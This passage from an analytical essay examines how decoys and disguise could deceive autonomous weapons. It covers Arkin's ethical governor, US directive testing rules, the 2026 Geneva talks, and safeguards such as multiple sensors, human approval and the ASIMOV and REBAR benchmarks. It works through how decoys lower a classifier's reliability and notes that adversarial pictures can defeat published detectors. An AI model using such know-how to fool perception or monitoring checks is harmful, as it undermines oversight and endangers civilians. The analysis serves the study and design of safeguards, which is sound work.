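| Correcting mistakes | Tests after changes to the software | The same, plus proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |

Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the new directive repeats the old list of causes of failure. Scharre (2023) calls the new directive's "provide sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than the old one's "ensure". It is also more realistic, because no finite set of tests can ensure that a weapon will work against an opponent who can invent something new.

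The rule about new countermeasures is the most relevant to deception. An approval covers a weapon's use against a certain kind of enemy, and the armed services must monitor whether changes in the weapon's surroundings call for more tests. If an enemy starts to use much better decoys, the old approval may no longer be valid.

The directive gives no figure for sufficient confidence. Statisticians can supply one for a fixed decoy. If a weapon makes no mistake in n independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent sure that its true error rate is below about

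3 ÷ n.

To show an error rate below 1 per cent, testers need about 300 faultless trials. But the result covers only the decoys they used, not the enemy's next design, so the requirement for quick reprogramming matters, and somebody has to play the enemy during tests and try to win.

Who decides which countermeasures are "realistic and practicable" matters as much. Testers can't reasonably be expected to imagine everything, but under this wording an optimistic programme office can also exclude the trick that later works. The 2023 directive adds that minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and does not mean never engaging. Arkin's governor has a stricter rule for permission to fire, since its default is not to, but its published demonstrations included no adversary and would not have met even the 2012 testing standard.

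Some weapons are exempt from the senior review but must still be tested. They include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against incoming attacks and engage only equipment. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in urgent cases. The 2012 waiver clause did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 clause omits this restriction, but another part of the directive still requires legal reviews of all these weapons, even though the United States isn't bound by Article 36.

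It is harder to find out how well officials follow such rules, because the results of weapons tests are mostly secret. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors questioned one official from each of 10 projects, out of more than 300 that use AI. Six had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Still, an army would rely on such monitoring to notice that its drones had begun to attack dummies. The office that teaches these guidelines had filled three of its ten authorized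 posts.

### Changes since 2023

The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, orders an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and doesn't mention countermeasures. The 2023 version of the directive was still in force when Trump signed, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. A legal commentary on Mondaq warned that the update could radically change the American approach, but the memorandum alone doesn't show whether the new version will keep the wording on adversaries.

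Other documents point towards more autonomy and quicker approval. Bloomberg's reporters saw an unpublished targeting doctrine from April 2026. Their article, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes the doctrine as saying that future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

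A memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September covers only counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. That exception matters because an enemy can change what a weapon faces while the weapon itself stays the same, as Russia's unarmed decoy drones show. The memo will do little harm if officials count a new decoy as a material change.

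### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The parties did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty.

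About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Russian objections to the rules of procedure had already caused some formal sessions to be cancelled. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed treaty negotiations, but Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the proposal did not get enough support. In October, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate an instrument in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a single state can't block a decision.

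None of these accounts of the November decision mentions decoys, spoofing or enemy countermeasures. Under the eleven guiding principles that the parties to the same talks had endorsed in 2019, states should consider safeguards against "hacking or data spoofing" when they develop or acquire such weapons. That covers false data sent to a machine, but the principles do not mention decoys, disguise or feigned surrender, and they are not binding.

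The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result and repeated its proposal to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The ban on targeting people would cover Arkin's governor no matter how well it perceived, because his simulated drone had orders to attack gatherings of soldiers. If the experts take up the ban on unpredictable weapons, they would have to consider deception. A weapon's owners may know how it will treat a real convoy but not what an enemy can make it mistake for one, and the experts would have to decide whether such a weapon is predictable.

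## Could a governor be built that expects deception?

Arkin and his colleagues never settled how the governor would combine the robot's own perception with outside intelligence. A designer who expected an enemy to deceive the robot could start by deciding this, and could also change the robot's sensors, rules and tactics, and the places where it may fight. Most of these changes make the robot fire less often, which may be what the enemy wants.

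### Deception as a hypothesis

The classifier in the earlier vehicle example had only two explanations for what it saw, a military vehicle or a civilian one. Suppose that engineers add a third, "decoy", to the governor's evidential reasoning, and that intelligence officers estimate that the area holds 100 military vehicles, 100 civilian ones and 300 decoys. Before the robot looks at a vehicle, the chances of the three are 20, 20 and 60 per cent. Bayes' rule multiplies each chance by the share of such vehicles that the classifier accepts as targets, then divides by the total:

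P(military | accepted) = (0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.90) ≈ 26%.

Without the third hypothesis, the result would be the earlier 98 per cent.

The classifier accepts military vehicles 47.5 times as often as ordinary civilian ones, so its acceptance is good evidence that the vehicle isn't an ordinary civilian one. But it accepts real military vehicles only 1.06 times as often as decoys, so its acceptance is almost no evidence that the vehicle is real.

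At 26 per cent the robot holds its fire, so the decoys protect the real vehicles. The enemy could get the same protection with far fewer than 300 decoys. If τ is 0.9, ten are enough to bring the figure just under 90 per cent and stop the robot attacking. The enemy may not need to build even ten if they can convince the robot's owners that they have, because the 60 per cent in the formula is a human estimate.

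The hypothesis is more useful against the worst deception, civilians made to look like soldiers. Suppose the software assigns a 3 per cent chance that a convoy is a column of buses with 100 passengers. An attack that killed everyone would then kill three civilians on average, and the governor could add this to its damage estimate before checking it against the table of tolerable harm. The original design would count no civilian deaths, because it treats a target that has passed the threshold as certain. The weakness is that the 3 per cent is hard to justify. Such deceptions are rare and nobody has counted them, so a commander who wanted to attack could always argue for a smaller number.

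### Sensors that fail for different reasons

A robot that considers decoys at least has a reason to look for differences between them and real vehicles. Suppose a second sensor, perhaps a heat sensor, accepts 90 per cent of the real vehicles that passed the first test, but only 10 per cent of the decoys and civilian vehicles. Each time such a sensor accepts a vehicle, the odds that the vehicle is real rather than a decoy rise ninefold.

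| Vehicles the robot may attack | Military vehicles, of 100 | Decoys, of 300 | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the first classifier | 95 | 270 | 26% |
| Also accepted by the second sensor | 86 | 27 | 76% |
| Also accepted by a third sensor like it | 77 | 3 | 97% |
| Accepted by the first two, when decoys fool the second 90% of the time | 86 | 243 | 26% |
| Accepted by any two of the three | 98 | 52 | 65% |

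Three good sensors almost restore the accuracy the robot had before the enemy built decoys, but the robot now misses 23 real vehicles instead of 5. If every sensor has to agree, the enemy can also save a real tank by hiding it from any one of them. Letting two out of three decide avoids this problem and finds nearly every real vehicle, but it wastes about a third of the attacks.

In the fourth row, the enemy designs his decoys to fool the second sensor too, so the extra hardware only adds expense and a few more missed targets. It may still help indirectly, because better decoys cost more. If a decoy that fools all three sensors 90 per cent of the time costs three times as much as the original, the same budget buys 100 of them instead of 300. About 51 per cent of the vehicles that pass all three tests are then real, which is poor for a weapon but twice as good as 26 per cent.

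Looking at a target repeatedly through the same camera is a limited check against deception. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated drone that identifies a target only if several conditions are met, including sufficient confidence, observations from different viewpoints and the same label in consecutive frames. These conditions should remove many errors caused by glare or a passing shadow, and a change of viewpoint might also expose a flat dummy. But a well-made solid decoy looks like a tank in every frame and from every side, so the drone could meet all the conditions and still misidentify it.

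### Proof that nobody is near

On the likely reading of Arkin's published procedure, a clinic does not block an attack if the robot hasn't noticed it. A designer could correct this by adding a condition that the robot must have searched the whole area its weapon could harm and found nothing protected there. If the robot hasn't searched the area, the condition is false and it cannot fire.

A search that finds nothing reduces the risk without removing it. If p is the chance that civilians are in the area and q is the chance that the search would detect them, then after an unsuccessful search the remaining chance is

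p′ = p(1 − q) ÷ (1 − pq).

Suppose the chance that civilians are present (p) is 20 per cent, and the chance that the sensors would detect them (q) is 90 per cent. If the sensors find no one, the chance that civilians are present (p′) falls to about 2.4 per cent. But if the civilians are in a cellar where the sensors can't detect them, q is close to zero and the risk is still about 20 per cent. The software therefore needs an accurate estimate of q for each kind of place, and an enemy who hides civilians near a decoy makes that estimate too high.

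The size of the weapon largely determines whether such a search is practical. In Arkin's demonstration, which uses invented figures, a GBU-12 bomb endangers non-combatants within 2,000 feet, so the robot would have to search about 1.2 square kilometres. A Hellfire missile endangers them within 20 feet, an area of roughly 120 square metres. The new condition would give the governor a reason, absent from its published algorithm, to choose the smaller weapon.

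Another possibility is to lower the standard of evidence for sparing people. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) gives the rules for a language model that directs military devices at a simulated checkpoint. If the model suspects that non-combatants are present, even with less than 90 per cent confidence, it must only observe and report. When someone's intentions are unclear, it defaults to defensive monitoring. These defaults are sensible, but the model still has to detect some sign of non-combatants before it can suspect they are there. Another rule forbids violent force unless "hostile intent is confirmed by sensor evidence", which makes the model as dependent on its sensors as Arkin's robot was.

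The drawback of these precautions is that an enemy can stop an attack by preventing the search. Smoke, a roof or a row of closed garages would be enough. In a city the robot might hardly ever fire. Arkin's critics would probably consider that a good result, though an army would disagree.

### Refusing the unfamiliar

Engineers can also have the robot refuse to classify anything too unlike its training pictures. One method compares the network's internal measurements of a new picture with those of the training pictures, and rejects the new picture if they differ too much. This defends well against surprises that aren't deliberate, such as the first snow of the winter.

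Such detection is much less reliable against an opponent. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, examined ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples and found ways to defeat them all, mostly by designing pictures that both satisfied the detector and misled the classifier. In 2022 the computer scientist Florian Tramèr proved that this kind of detection is almost as hard as correct classification. Anyone with a detector that reliably catches changes up to a certain size could, in principle, turn it into a classifier that withstands changes half as large, but the conversion would need an impractical amount of computing.

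His proof gives buyers a reason to be suspicious of nearly perfect detectors. The most robust classifier in Bunzel's 2026 comparison still mislabelled about a quarter of simple pictures under attack, so a company that claims to detect comparable attacks almost perfectly is also implying a breakthrough in classification. The claim may be true, but the company needs to show results against attackers who knew about the detector and tried to get past it.

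A good decoy looks familiar because its builder copied a real vehicle, so a test for unfamiliarity will pass it. The test might even reject camouflaged real vehicles more often than decoys, as a higher τ might.

After a rejection, the governor should hold its fire if it can't identify the target. If it can't identify something beside the target, it must still include that thing in the damage estimate. An unrecognised shape next to a convoy might be an ambulance of a type the engineers never photographed, and a cautious governor would count it as an ambulance until it could identify the shape.

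A robot that learned from experience could learn to recognise new decoys during a war. In a 2017 Robohub interview, *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, Arkin said that his team had deliberately prevented this because it feared that a robot would start to generalise its targets in the field. He accepted learning after the action. This restriction protects civilians from an enemy who might teach the robot to attack them, but it also means that a new decoy will keep working until people change the software.

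The ethical adaptor in Arkin's architecture can correct some mistakes in the field. Arkin told Robohub that if an attack does more damage than predicted, the adaptor makes the robot less likely to fire in similar circumstances, and eventually the robot stops attacking altogether. He compared this to guilt. This might limit a series of attacks on disguised buses if the robot recognised afterwards whom it had killed. But the adaptor reacts to excessive damage, and a missile wasted on an empty dummy causes none. An enemy might also switch the robot off by making the damage look worse than it was.

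### Making a target show what it is

Arkin suggested risky tactics for doubtful cases, including approaching a suspect, deliberately exposing the robot to see whether the suspect attacks, and reconnaissance by fire, which means shooting at or near a suspected position to provoke a response. These tactics differ greatly in what they reveal and whom they endanger.

The best option against a decoy is to approach it. A ground robot that drives up to a canvas tank can identify it with an ordinary camera, and if the tank is real, the robot may be damaged but nobody is hurt. This is harder for a drone, which has to fly low to get a better view. An enemy who knows this can put an anti-aircraft gun beside the decoy and use the decoy as bait. The owners then lose a drone instead of a missile, which may be worse for them, but civilians are safer.

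Deliberate exposure works on fighters who want to attack the robot. It does nothing to a dummy, and a patient fighter can ignore it. Some civilians will run from an armed robot coming towards them, and the robot could mistake this for a sign of guilt.

Reconnaissance by fire is much worse. Suppose that a man with a rifle is equally likely to be a fighter or a farmer, and that 30 per cent of fighters and 5 per cent of armed farmers shoot back when a robot fires near them. If he shoots, the chance that he is a fighter rises from 50 to 86 per cent. If he doesn't, it falls only to 42 per cent, so the test usually frightens someone and yields very little information. Of every hundred armed farmers tested, five shoot back and become targets because of the test. The warning shots can also hit people. Firing at a man because it is unclear whether he is a civilian would conflict with the legal duty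 to presume that he is one. The tactic may be acceptable against an apparently empty vehicle in open country, where a real crew might respond and a decoy would not.

Arkin's robot would probe only targets below the threshold. A governor that expects deception would also inspect some of the targets it is confident about, chosen at random so that the enemy can't predict which. In the vehicle example, inspecting 20 accepted vehicles would expose about 15 decoys. The margin of error on so small a sample is nearly 20 percentage points either way, but the result would still refute a λ of 98 per cent. It would also provide the estimate needed for the deception hypothesis, which would otherwise be a guess. The inspection would have to be repeated, since the enemy can change the number and design of the decoys.

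### Choosing where the robot may fight

A weapon can also be restricted to places where a mistake would harm few civilians. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, takes this idea seriously even though he wants autonomous weapons banned. He thinks their use against insurgents, or against infantry in cities, is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. But he doesn't think the arguments about discrimination rule out ethical use in limited roles against particular kinds of target.

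His examples show that identifying a target depends heavily on the setting. Old tanks stand in playgrounds for children to climb on. In many countries men carry rifles as a matter of honour, and neutral peacekeepers may be present near a battle. Even at sea, an autonomous submarine has to distinguish warships from merchant ships, and a foreign warship may be passing through. Nobody intends to deceive in these cases, but a weapon that relied on appearance could still be wrong about all of them.

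Arkin also favoured narrow tasks and gave Robohub a further reason for them. He said it was impossible to capture all the laws of war in software, so engineers should encode only those that a narrow task requires. This is a good reason, but his two examples, clearing buildings and hunting snipers, are less convincing where deception is concerned. Both involve buildings, where families may be sheltering and an enemy has many places to hide people or stage a false threat.

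Empty settings reduce the harm from deception more than they reduce the chance of it. The number of civilians endangered depends on how many false targets the robot attacks and how many people are near each one. In a desert there may be almost no one nearby, so even 270 attacks on decoys would mainly waste ammunition. The enemy can still choose where to put a decoy, but to endanger civilians he has to bring them to it or lure the robot out of its permitted area, for example with false navigation signals.

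Deception can endanger civilians even where there are few of them. In February 1915 Germany declared the seas around Britain a war zone. British ships had been flying neutral flags to avoid attack, and Germany warned that its attacks might therefore hit neutral ships. Its submarine commanders became less willing to trust a neutral flag on any ship. A navy that sent autonomous submarines into busy shipping lanes might face the same pressure to treat doubtful merchant ships as hostile, and it could make its whole fleet do so with one software update.

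### A person who knows something else

Requiring a person to approve each attack is the most familiar safeguard. Its value against deception depends on what that person knows. Suppose an operator sees only the drone's own video and approves 95 per cent of the real vehicles and 90 per cent of the decoys that the classifier has accepted. The share of real targets rises from 26 to 27 per cent. If a scout's report or a photograph from the previous day lets him approve 90 per cent of the real vehicles and only 10 per cent of the decoys, the share rises to 76 per cent, the same as with the second sensor.

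Unlike such a sensor, a person can telephone a nearby hospital or remember that the last three convoys on that road were dummies. But he needs time and a reason to be suspicious, and a screen that shows "enemy convoy, 98 per cent" gives him neither. It would help if the screen also showed the chance of deception, its likely consequences, and what information the machine lacked.

Requiring human approval also gives up many of the advantages for which armies want autonomy. Sparrow notes that remote control of drones uses a lot of satellite capacity, and that an enemy could attack the satellites. He adds that submarines have to remain silent to survive, and that air combat may require decisions within seconds. He also says that flying drones is extremely boring most of the time, and that fatigue and error remain significant causes of accidents. Approving hundreds of mostly correct proposals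 may well cause similar fatigue. Forty robots that each propose three attacks an hour would generate 120 decisions an hour, which would keep ten people busy full time if each decision took five minutes. Sparrow doubts that human oversight solves the problem of poor discrimination.

Designers have to decide whether a person who knows better may order the robot to fire as well as to hold fire. Arkin's two overrides allow both. Under the stricter checkpoint rules mentioned above, an operator cannot override safety constraints or rules of engagement. That protects civilians from a reckless operator and from an enemy who has captured the controls, but it would also prevent a well-informed operator from correcting the robot when it mistook a disguised gun for an ambulance.

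### What the governor's successors test

By 2017 Arkin was adapting his governor for a setting without an enemy. His "intervening ethical governor" was meant for people with early-stage Parkinson's disease and their carers. The disease can stiffen a patient's face so that a carer misreads his feelings. The robot steps in when, for example, one of them shouts or starts to leave the room, and its rules come from occupational therapy guides instead of the laws of war. Arkin told Robohub that the hard part was recognising when someone's dignity was suffering. That is also a problem of perception, but the patient and the carer have little reason to deceive the robot.

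Researchers have since generalised the idea of checking a machine's behaviour against rules while it runs. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) turns social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules into limits on what a system may do. Enforcement software then steers the system so that it stays in states that follow the rules. This is more flexible than blocking a shot at the last moment, but it still requires accurate information, because software with false information about the system's situation may steer it into a state that breaks the rules.

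Most recent military work in this area concerns tests. In January 2024 DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited proposals for benchmarks to measure how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to carry it out. The programme builds no weapons and designs no algorithms for them. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December, with recipients including Kitware, Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales.

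ASIMOV's call for proposals lists "adversarial deception" among the complications that testers should add as scenarios become harder, and mentions perfidy as a possible complication in the second year. This is a clear advance on Arkin's two missions. But the programme's stated objective is to measure how weapons reason about ethical problems, not how well their software detects and classifies objects. If testers applied that distinction strictly, a robot that bombed a column of disguised buses could get a good mark for reasoning correctly from a false label. They could avoid this by scoring whether the robot considered deception and looked for more evidence. The plan also allows a stricter test, because DARPA says a benchmark might record the accuracy of target identification.

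In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), of the University of New South Wales in Australia, propose ways to weigh ethical considerations automatically during large numbers of simulations. They assume that acceptable measures for those considerations already exist, and they give more weight to measures that vary more between simulated situations. If casualties are high in every scenario, for instance, they help little in choosing between the options and receive less weight. By the same logic, the risk of deception would count for little in simulations where nobody ever tries to deceive the weapon.

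*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests for legal risk and moral harm in language models that advise commanders. It calls such benchmarks necessary but insufficient, partly because they cannot fully anticipate how a model will behave under real conditions. Those conditions include an enemy who studies the model.

The REBAR benchmark offers the best view of how a published test treats deception. DARPA funded the work by Diller and colleagues under a programme they don't name. It was very probably ASIMOV, since they use its five ethical principles, several of them work at Kitware, and Duality AI (2025), which makes the simulator they used, announced that it was supporting Kitware's ASIMOV team. Diller and colleagues broke the principles down into 135 things that a computer can observe, such as whether a drone recognised a particular vehicle. They then ran a simulated drone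 that searches for objects such as a mobile radar and reports them.

The team generated 215 versions of the mission by varying the drone's direction of approach, how well the target was concealed, and how many civilians were present and how close they were. The wider framework can also vary the weather and degrade the drone's satellite navigation. Concealment is an enemy tactic, but the team reports no decoys, disguises or false surrenders in the published tests. The researchers state that simulation can't quantify "physical resilience to adversarial manipulation".

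The drone recognised civilians and enemies well and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in the easier versions. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely. This supports part of Arkin's case, because the drone had most of the facts it needed but lacked an effective rule for acting on them, which a governor is designed to supply.

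Their framework could test deception with modest changes. It lets testers replace the drone's real vision software with a simulated version that reports either the truth or a degraded form of it, so they can separate errors of perception from errors of reasoning. Testers could have that module report a row of dummies as an enemy convoy, then see whether the drone asks for another look or marks the target at once. This would be the third mission that Arkin's team never ran. It would measure how the drone responds to a successful deception, but not how easily an enemy could achieve one.

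The scoring would need care. Each factor that makes a task harder, such as rain, fog or altitude, gets a rating from 10 to 100, and a test's difficulty is the lowest of these ratings. A flight in thick fog without rain therefore counts as easy, because passing it is no evidence that a drone can cope with rain. If the benchmark's designers added decoys as another factor, every identification test without decoys would drop to a difficulty of 10, however bad the weather. Failures also affect a separate "confidence" figure rather than the score directly. In the team's worked example, a drone that fails an easy task gets a higher score but a lower confidence than one that passes everything. An official who looked only at the score could approve a weapon that decoys had fooled repeatedly.
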